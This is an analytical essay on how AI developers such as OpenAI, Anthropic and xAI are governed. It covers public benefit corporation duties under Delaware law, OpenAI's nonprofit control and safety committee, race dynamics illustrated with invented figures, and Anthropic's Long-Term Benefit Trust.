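Suppose one plan earns a company $10 million more than another but does outsiders $15 million more harm. If directors count each dollar of outsiders' losses as a fraction *w* of a dollar of shareholders' money, they should choose the less harmful plan when *w* is above two thirds (15*w* > 10). Jensen's objection is that unless someone fixes *w* beforehand, directors can choose whichever plan they like and then pick a weight that justifies it. Bebchuk and Tallarita complain that supporters of a wider duty have generally offered no method for making such trade-offs, and have often let corporate leaders decide who counts as a stakeholder.

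"The benefit of humanity" is harder to define and measure than market value. It may include the interests of people not yet born, as well as those of customers who gain from a cheap AI service and workers it replaces. Market value is a number, so when two bidders compete to buy a company for cash, anyone can check whether the board took the higher offer.

Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on how much weight a company gives the public's welfare. A company can also avoid choosing a weight by pursuing profit within a fixed limit, for example by refusing to release any model whose chance of causing a serious accident is above a stated level. This gives managers a single goal, as Jensen wanted. But somebody still has to choose the limit and estimate the risk, and the limit does little good if the board can relax it whenever it becomes expensive.

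Outsiders can more easily check narrower promises, such as a promise to finish certain tests before a release or to publish the results. A company could keep every such promise and still harm humanity, but people would at least find out if it broke one.

### If a careful company holds back, does a worse one win?

Friedman warned that customers and employees could desert a socially responsible company for less scrupulous ones. Hart and Zingales show that competition does not always have this effect. In an example with figures invented to fit their formula, a company can make a million units of a product for $6 each by a dirty method or $8 each by a clean one. If the price is $10, choosing the clean method costs the owners $2 million. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method would lose money, so giving up the dirty one means closing the company. But the dirty method now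 earns only $1 million, so the owners lose half as much by giving it up. Hart and Zingales add that managers and staff may care more about keeping the company alive.

The case changes when a company has only one competitor, which is already dirty. If the clean company has higher costs, it loses the market, and the competitor may then do more damage than the clean company would have done in its place. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, and leave the question open.

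For AI companies, the answer depends partly on how the danger arises. Suppose a careful company can rush its next model, with a 2% chance of disaster, or take its time, with a 1% chance. A less careful competitor would run a 4% risk. Assume only the first company to reach a certain level of ability can cause the disaster, and the careful company is sure to be first if it rushes. If it takes its time, the competitor gets there first with probability *q*, and the overall risk is 4% × *q* + 1% × (1 − *q*), or 1% + 3% × *q*. This is more than 2% when *q* is above one third, so rushing is then safer for the public.

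The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if the careful company rushes | Risk if it takes its time | When rushing is safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described above | 2% | 1% + 3% × *q* | *q* above 33% |
| The competitor has a 20% chance of being first even if the company rushes | 2.4% | 1% + 3% × *q* | *q* above 47% |
| The competitor's risk is also 2% | 2% | 1% + 1% × *q* | never |
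| Both models come out, and each adds its own risk | about 6% | about 5% | never |

So the objection succeeds only if a competitor is close behind, is clearly more careless than the company would be in a rush, and would create a danger that the company can prevent by developing the technology first. It also fails if the company's haste makes the competitor hurry too, or if a pause would persuade the competitor to pause. A lead does the public little good if the company never uses it to slow down. A law binding every developer would remove much of the problem, at least for competitors within its reach, which is a point in favour of the external rules that Bebchuk and Tallarita prefer.

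No company knows *q*, and most people think they are careful. If two companies each believe the other is the careless one, both will rush, and the public will face a hurried model whichever wins. This can happen even if both boards care only about humanity. Directors also have little incentive to question the reasoning that the world needs their company to stay ahead, because that conclusion makes the most money.

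Both AI developers with mission guardians have argued along these lines. Anthropic has said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI said in a 2018 statement of principles that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence the technology's effects on society. In the same statement, it also committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

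## What does becoming a public benefit corporation change?

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and their charters include promises to benefit humanity. A PBC's directors may give up some of the shareholders' money to protect other people, and may say openly that this is their reason. They must consider those people before deciding, but the law does not specify how much weight to give anyone, so the board can usually choose profit instead.

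### The balancing duty

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Delaware created the form in August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for lawyers (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). Ordinary company law applies to a PBC except where the current rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter differ.

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. Almost any kind of effect qualifies, including artistic, religious, medical and technological ones, so an AI company could meet this requirement by naming a benefit unrelated to AI, such as support for the arts.

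That company's directors would still have to think about AI accidents, because section 365 requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. People whom an AI model could seriously harm presumably count as materially affected, whatever the charter promises. Section 365 does not rank the three interests. Unlike British law, it makes other people's interests goals in themselves.

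When directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's, they fulfil their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Judges do not redo the balancing. This test resembles the business judgment rule, except that helping outsiders can be a sound reason for a decision even if the company never profits from it.

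A director can own a lot of the company's shares and still count as disinterested. Under a 2020 Delaware rule, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest over a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to release a model now or in six months, the owners gain $1 billion from the early release. A director with 1% of the shares would gain $10 million and could still vote on the release date. A director who also owned a business waiting to buy the model might have a conflict.

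Directors who do a poor job of balancing shareholders' interests against the public's are unlikely to pay for it themselves. If they had no conflict of interest, their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on damages and on reimbursing directors' legal costs. Since 2020 this has been the default, which a company can opt out of, but before then a company had to write it into its charter. Where it applies, a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for the failure, just as it can for carelessness.

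The public gains no rights of its own. Directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person would gain from the charter's public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The victim of an AI accident might still be able to sue the company for damages under other laws, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests against the public's.

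### A report that the board writes about itself

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts about the company's progress based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

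The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The directors of an AI company could report how many scientists use its models and leave out how often the models helped someone plan a crime. A charter can require the company to issue statements more often, publish them or have an outsider certify them, but Delaware law requires none of this. Experts told ABC News that the mechanisms Anthropic describes give the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Listing on an exchange helps a little, because anyone who buys a share becomes entitled to the statement.

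The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish a report every year on its progress towards its mission. OpenAI signed the memorandum so that the state would not object to its restructuring. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) expected the first report soon and asked OpenAI to include how it is preparing for its promise to stop competing with a safer project, and what staff and funding its safety committee has.

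According to ABC News, Anthropic has promised that at least 5% of its shares will go into a fund for the public's benefit, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. Because these pledges include numbers, outsiders can more easily check whether they are kept. But a company can give generously to charity and still release a dangerous model, so the pledges cannot replace a report on how the board balanced safety against revenue.

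### Either choice can be lawful

In the release example, a PBC's directors don't have to believe that waiting will eventually benefit shareholders. They can record in the minutes that waiting will cost shareholders $1 billion, and that they are doing it because releasing the model now would leave outsiders $4 billion worse off. A shareholder could no longer use those minutes to make the Dodge brothers' argument against Henry Ford.

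The same directors could also release the model. Suppose they count each dollar of outsiders' losses as a fraction *w* of a dollar of shareholders' money. They should then release it if

1 > 4*w*,

that is, if *w* is below one quarter. Section 365 doesn't set *w*. Directors might defend a low figure by arguing that the shareholders paid for the model and that protecting strangers is mainly the government's job. Even directors who count everybody's dollars equally could release the model if they expected its users to gain more than $3 billion from having it sooner.

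The public benefit named in the charter may not settle the matter either. If that benefit is the responsible development of AI, one director may think responsibility means testing for another six months, while another may think it means getting a useful medical tool to patients.

The directors cannot ignore outsiders. If they never consider how an accident could harm other people, they have not balanced the competing interests, and their decision is hardly informed. An extreme decision might also fail the test of sound judgment. Suppose the early release would gain shareholders only $1 million and still cost outsiders $4 billion. To justify it, the directors would have to value an outsider's dollar at less than one four-thousandth of a shareholder's. A judge might well find that no sensible person would do so, but few real decisions will be that lopsided, and the figures will be much less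 certain.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, in which they may consider only the company's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If the release in the example is a safety decision, the directors may not count the owners' $1 billion. They should then wait unless they expect an early release to benefit people other than shareholders by more than the $4 billion loss.

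| Board | May it wait purely to protect outsiders? | May it release now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Delaware company | No, it needs a commercial reason | Yes, and it need not count outsiders' losses |
| Typical PBC | Yes | Yes, after weighing outsiders' losses |
| OpenAI, on safety and security | Yes | Only if releasing serves the mission |

Much therefore depends on what "safety and security" covers. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Halting a model that can build weapons is clearly a safety decision. Cutting the price of a chatbot that some teenagers use too much could be a safety decision or an ordinary commercial one, and if it is commercial, the directors may consider the revenue.

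For OpenAI, becoming a PBC weakened the mission's legal priority. Not For Private Gain notes that under the structure OpenAI used from 2019 to 2025, profit was subordinate to the mission in all decisions, but now it is subordinate only in decisions about safety and security. When an ordinary company becomes a PBC, by contrast, its directors gain a duty to people other than shareholders.

### Selling the company

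Section 365 makes no exception for a sale, so a PBC's directors must balance the three interests even when *Revlon* would require an ordinary board to seek the best price. For example, one bidder might plan to release a risky model immediately and offer $1 billion more than an equally reliable bidder who plans to wait. A PBC's board could accept the lower offer because of the danger to outsiders, or accept the higher one after considering that danger.

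The law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that a public benefit charter is meant to keep directors out of the position he believes Twitter's board was in when Elon Musk bid for the company. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed their doubts about Musk against his price.

This freedom mostly helps a board refuse an offer. Shareholders normally vote on a merger, so the directors can reject the reckless bidder but cannot make the shareholders accept $1 billion less from the careful one. The careful bidder may also abandon its promise to wait after the purchase. The directors could write that promise into the contract, but they would need to find somebody with a reason to enforce it, since the old shareholders will no longer have a stake in the company.

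Directors could also misuse the freedom by favouring a bidder who has promised to keep them in their jobs and claiming that their choice benefits humanity. Section 365 protects only disinterested directors, so a court could examine such a sale more closely. It would be harder to catch directors who simply disliked the higher bidder.

### What the two charters promise

Anthropic has changed its stated purpose once. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the company's Delaware filings, found that its 2021 charter gave the purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later charters, up to 2024, replaced these words with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Another amendment in September 2026 kept this wording, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).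 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, gives the same purpose.

The newer wording is broader. Preventing a catastrophe fits more naturally under "long term benefit" than under cultural, social and technological improvement. The newer wording also gives directors a reason to consider people who are not yet born. But a board can defend almost anything as good for humanity in the long term, including a hasty release that keeps the company ahead of careless competitors. Nobody will be able to check the result for decades.

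OpenAI's PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Anthropic's purpose is an activity, developing and maintaining AI responsibly, while OpenAI's is an outcome that the company could in principle achieve by letting someone else build AGI. Not For Private Gain argues that in some circumstances OpenAI's mission might require it not to compete. Anthropic's directors could also decide to stop building more powerful models, since the balancing duty covers the interests of everyone the company affects, but their charter's stated purpose would support that decision less than OpenAI's would.

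OpenAI's phrase "all of humanity" also raises the question of how benefits are distributed, which Anthropic's wording leaves open. If AGI made most people richer and a few countries much poorer, OpenAI's directors could hardly call the mission a complete success. But OpenAI's purpose refers only to AGI, so its directors would have to decide how far the mission applies to a product that is useful and somewhat risky but falls well short of AGI.

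Neither purpose includes a test that a company could clearly fail. An article in Tech Policy Press, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, proposed that OpenAI use the PBC's charter to define safe AGI and what it means for AGI to benefit everyone. A charter is public, so anyone could then compare the company's conduct with those definitions.

OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, gives more detail, including a promise to stop competing with a safer project. Despite its name, the Charter is not a certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to agree that the PBC would use these principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain considers this an important concession, but adds that the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the PBC legally.

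### Getting in and getting out

Delaware has repeatedly made it easier to become a PBC. At first, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its shares. By 2019 the threshold was two thirds, as the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. In 2020 the state lowered it to a majority of the outstanding shares, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The same change applied to giving up PBC status and to mergers that exchange shares in one kind of company for shares in the other.

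A majority of outstanding shares is harder to reach than a majority of votes cast, because unvoted shares count against the proposal. If the owners of 80% of the shares vote, a change needs more than 62.5% of their votes. Under the two-thirds rule, it would have needed about 83%.

The 2020 amendments also abolished the special appraisal rights for such conversions. Appraisal lets shareholders who oppose a change make the company pay them a fair price for their shares, set by a court. It protected investors who had not agreed to a social mission, but it could also make a conversion expensive. Wilson Sonsini welcomed the changes in *2020 Delaware Statutory Amendments Reduce Barriers to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2020) as a help to companies that care about social and environmental issues. The lower vote requirement equally helps companies that want to give up public benefit status.

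Elon Musk's company xAI shows how little public benefit status can mean when a company's owners no longer want it. xAI was formed on 9 March 2023, according to a record in the Nevada Business Portal's *Filing History* (2023). It adopted Nevada's version of the form, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, which is more than Delaware requires.

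By May 2024, about fourteen months after its formation, xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. No mission guardian chose its directors or could veto the change. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported the change only the following year, citing records that CNBC found. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its own mission. The episode shows that an AI company can adopt a public purpose and drop it before most people notice. But it is a single case under Nevada law, and it doesn't show that xAI became less careful after the change.

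OpenAI would find it harder to give up PBC status. Under the memorandum with California, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its charter's mission statement or sell the company. The nonprofit must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to either. This requirement would prevent a departure as quiet as xAI's, but it does not itself give the attorney general the power to block one.

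Anthropic has other obstacles to dropping its PBC status. In Delaware, a board must propose a change to the charter before the shareholders vote on it. When all seven seats are filled, a majority of Anthropic's board has to include at least one of the four directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders, who have most of the votes on general matters, could also block the change if it counts as a general matter. Delaware does not require a company to remain a PBC, so the public is relying on particular people at both companies to keep the form.

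### Much larger than any earlier PBC

Before Anthropic, the PBCs on American stock exchanges included the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and the software company Veeva Systems. Veeva listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, when it was worth roughly $40 billion. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) reports that companies have increasingly converted, both before and after listing, since Delaware changed its rules in 2020.

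In November 2026, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That is more than twice what Veeva was worth when it converted to a public benefit corporation. In May, investors had valued all of Anthropic at $965 billion.

The older companies' experience is therefore a weak guide. A faulty pair of glasses or a rejected insurance claim mostly hurts one customer, who can complain or go elsewhere, so a board can often serve the public and the shareholders with the same decision. An AI company's directors may have to choose between the public and the shareholders, with much more at stake for both. Giving up 1% of a trillion-dollar company's value to protect outsiders would cost its shareholders $10 billion, and they would have good reason to object.

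Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. She noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become more cautious about dangerous questions, and wondered whether the companies would rethink these restrictions as they compete with open Chinese models that will answer nearly anything. A PBC's directors could lawfully keep the restrictions even if the company lost customers. They could also relax some if they had considered the people who might be hurt and concluded that the revenue, or the good the company could do with it, was worth the risk.

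## Can a nonprofit keep control of a commercial AI company?

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the power to appoint every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and outsiders would find it hard to take that power away. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, so they may not want to use the power against it.

### From a charity to a capped-profit company

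OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) created a Delaware non-stock corporation. It has no shares, so nobody can own it, collect its profits or sell control of it. OpenAI's charitable purpose, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to advance "the private gain of any person". The directors owe their duties to that purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that for OpenAI these are "all of humanity".

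A nonprofit can accept gifts but cannot sell shares, which makes it harder to raise the billions of dollars an AI company needs for computing. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI said at the time that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary at once, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees.

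### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI and each investor agreed in advance to cap the investor's return at a multiple of the money invested, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

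OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated these multiples case by case, and Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits.

The cap did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure. Until the first investors had made 100 times their money, they gained from extra profit as shareholders in any other company do. They lost that incentive only once they reached the cap. The cap mattered most if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, because most of that wealth would then go to a charity.

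### The plan OpenAI abandoned

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain put the stake then under discussion, reportedly worth about $30 billion, at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

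The plan would also have removed most of the influence that the attorneys general had over OpenAI. They supervise charities, and could oversee OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it. If the public benefit corporation had neglected its mission, only its shareholders could have sued.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, started a review in October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's open letter argued that giving up control would breach the nonprofit's duty to the public. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

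OpenAI backed down on 5 May 2025, when Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control. He said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI did not concede the wider argument. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days later, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

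### What ordinary shares gave investors

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a different restructuring, a recapitalization in which the owners exchanged one kind of financial claim for another. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and everyone with a capped stake received ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

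For the nonprofit, this was a trade between moderate success and extreme success. Suppose that all the caps together added up to an amount *C*, and that the company eventually produced a total value of *V* for everyone with a stake. Under the old terms the nonprofit would receive *V* − *C* once the investors and employees had reached their caps, and nothing from this source before then. Under the new terms it receives 0.26*V*. The old terms are better for it when

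*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*,

that is, when *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*. OpenAI has not disclosed its caps, so the $2 trillion figure for *C* in this table is invented:

| Total value | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | about $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

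The calculation leaves out a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before 2025. It also does not include the shares that the company will issue to new investors, which will shrink the Foundation's 26% stake.

To partly offset the lost windfall, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not disclosed the amount, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the windfall the public has lost. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public. The Foundation's safety committee decides whether to halt releases, and its members now work for a charity that will be much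 richer if the company grows quickly.

The nonprofit lost its special rights over AGI as well as money. OpenAI used to say that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. In principle, the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. It now has only its general powers over directors and safety.

### What the attorneys general required

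Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, to create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, or to change its governance guidelines. These approvals are meant to keep control from passing to new investors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

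The other shareholders' right to remove some directors by a two-thirds vote is a small threat to this control. If each share has one vote, they would have struggled to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes in October 2025. Without Microsoft, which owned about 27% of the shares, they had only 47%. Even with Microsoft, they would have needed the votes of about 90% of the shares that the Foundation did not own. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacement for any director they removed.

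OpenAI Group's directors and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must both consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The committee oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

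A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The contract is not public, and neither is the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum refers to "model development" as well as deployment, which suggests the committee could intervene before a model is finished. But outsiders cannot check whether it could stop a training run.

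The committee would need good information to use these powers. The company must give the Foundation free access to the research, models and employees that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The attorneys general also kept a role for themselves. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of the company every quarter. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a proposed sale of the company or a change to its mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general now have authority over less of OpenAI's business than they did before 2025, but may supervise it more actively.

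Soon afterwards OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Fortune (2026) reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, had noticed the change and found it worrying. The change probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not in its tax forms, and the rule on safety decisions applies with or without the word.

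### The same people on both boards

OpenAI's description of its structure lists eight Foundation directors. Seven of them, including Altman, also serve on the board of OpenAI Group. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who joined both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

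If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for neglecting the mission, a majority of its own board, six of eleven directors, would have to agree. Only two of the eleven are not on the company's board, so at least four would have to vote against a board they belong to.

OpenAI says that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings can learn about a dangerous project early, and two boards with different members might block each other for months. Before 2025 a single board also dealt with both money and mission, but it belonged to the nonprofit and its duty was to the mission. Now directors who sit on both boards have that duty when they act for the nonprofit, but must balance the mission against shareholders' interests when they act for the company.

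This should not matter legally for safety decisions, since both boards must consider only the mission when making them. The boards' duties differ on questions such as lobbying, prices, or how many of the company's engineers should work for the Foundation without charge. In a negotiation over those engineers, the same people would represent both the company and the Foundation.

The attorneys general's main answer is annual training for directors who serve on both boards, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. OpenAI's 2019 rule was stricter because it barred directors with a financial stake from voting whenever money and mission might conflict. The memorandum has no such rule. It requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board judges who is independent. *Not For Private Gain* points out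 that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she said that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

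When OpenAI promised in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, replied that this mostly preserved an arrangement that had "failed to uphold the enterprise's nonprofit mission", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). He accused OpenAI of rushing risky products to market since its board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, far more than Microsoft or Google had. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* claims that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation since then, with the nonprofit only formally in control. These criticisms give a reason to doubt that formal control is enough, but Weissman made them before the attorneys general had secured their conditions, so they do not show that the new safety rules have failed.

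The Foundation's powers could even protect the company's leaders. Not For Private Gain argues that if most directors are loyal to the company, the right to appoint directors mainly strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk.

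### Two directors without a vote at the company

The attorneys general required some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. The Foundation also had until late October 2026 to have a second director who does not serve on the company's board.

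Christiano's appointment met that condition. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is still an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

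Neither man can vote on the company's budget, strategy or chief executive. Both vote as members of the safety committee, which can halt a release without the company board's agreement. But the memorandum bars only the committee's chair from the company's board, so the committee's other members may serve on both.

The committee has used some of its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. This is better evidence of the committee's power than a contract clause, although he did not say which models the committee delayed or why.

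Other evidence is less encouraging. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, part-time directors would struggle to follow the work of thousands of employees. The attorneys general had given the nonprofit the final say on safety, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

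Even as a grantmaker, the Foundation has started slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is about 0.5% of its stake, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion. American law would require a private foundation to spend about 5% a year.

Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an article on an e-commerce news site, describes an analysis of OpenAI's bylaws by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could once fire Altman. Since October 2025, by this account, firing him has required two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. If there are eight of them, any three can block his dismissal. The Foundation could replace those directors, but they would make up most of the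 people voting on whether to do so.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share offering in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Three months later, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By 1 December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027. Money may also have affected the timing. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that investor demand was weaker than OpenAI had expected. The company had been seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

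A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the right to appoint directors depends on the Class N shares, not the size of its stake. Issuing new shares would weaken that control slightly. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, for example, the other shareholders would need the votes of about 78% of their own shares to remove a director against its wishes, instead of 90%.

Not For Private Gain knew of no changes to OpenAI Group's charter between the recapitalization and September 2026. It has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing. It also wants more detail on OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity. OpenAI has not explained whether it would issue new shares, which would reduce every owner's stake, or whether the shares could come from the Foundation's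 stake.

Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange could address part of Aprill's complaint about secrecy. The company would have to publish a prospectus explaining the votes attached to each class of shares, as Anthropic did, and investors would have good reason to ask for the contract that lets a charity's committee stop the company from releasing its products.

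## Can an independent trust hold a company to its mission?

Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors but own none of the company and have no seats on its board. This avoids the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, and outside shareholders cannot vote out the directors the trust elects. However, a committee of Anthropic's board can contest one of the trust's four choices and ask employees to decide, and the trust needs that fourth seat for a majority.

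### How the trust got its votes

When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could hold. Anthropic promised that this stock would let the trust elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would first fill one of the board's five seats, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Series C and later investors got their own seat.

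The gradual start let Anthropic see how the trustees behaved before giving them full power, but it also meant the trust could not outvote anyone in its first years. The board later grew to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the company's first public share sale, dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026.

The LTBT is a common-law trust, in which trustees hold property and must use it as a founding agreement directs. The property is now a single Class T share. The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board, though the 2023 design also entitled them to advance notice of certain important board actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but Anthropic's October filing gives Class T no vote on matters that go to shareholders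 generally.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

Lichtenberg reported that the trust had four members and one vacancy in late October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

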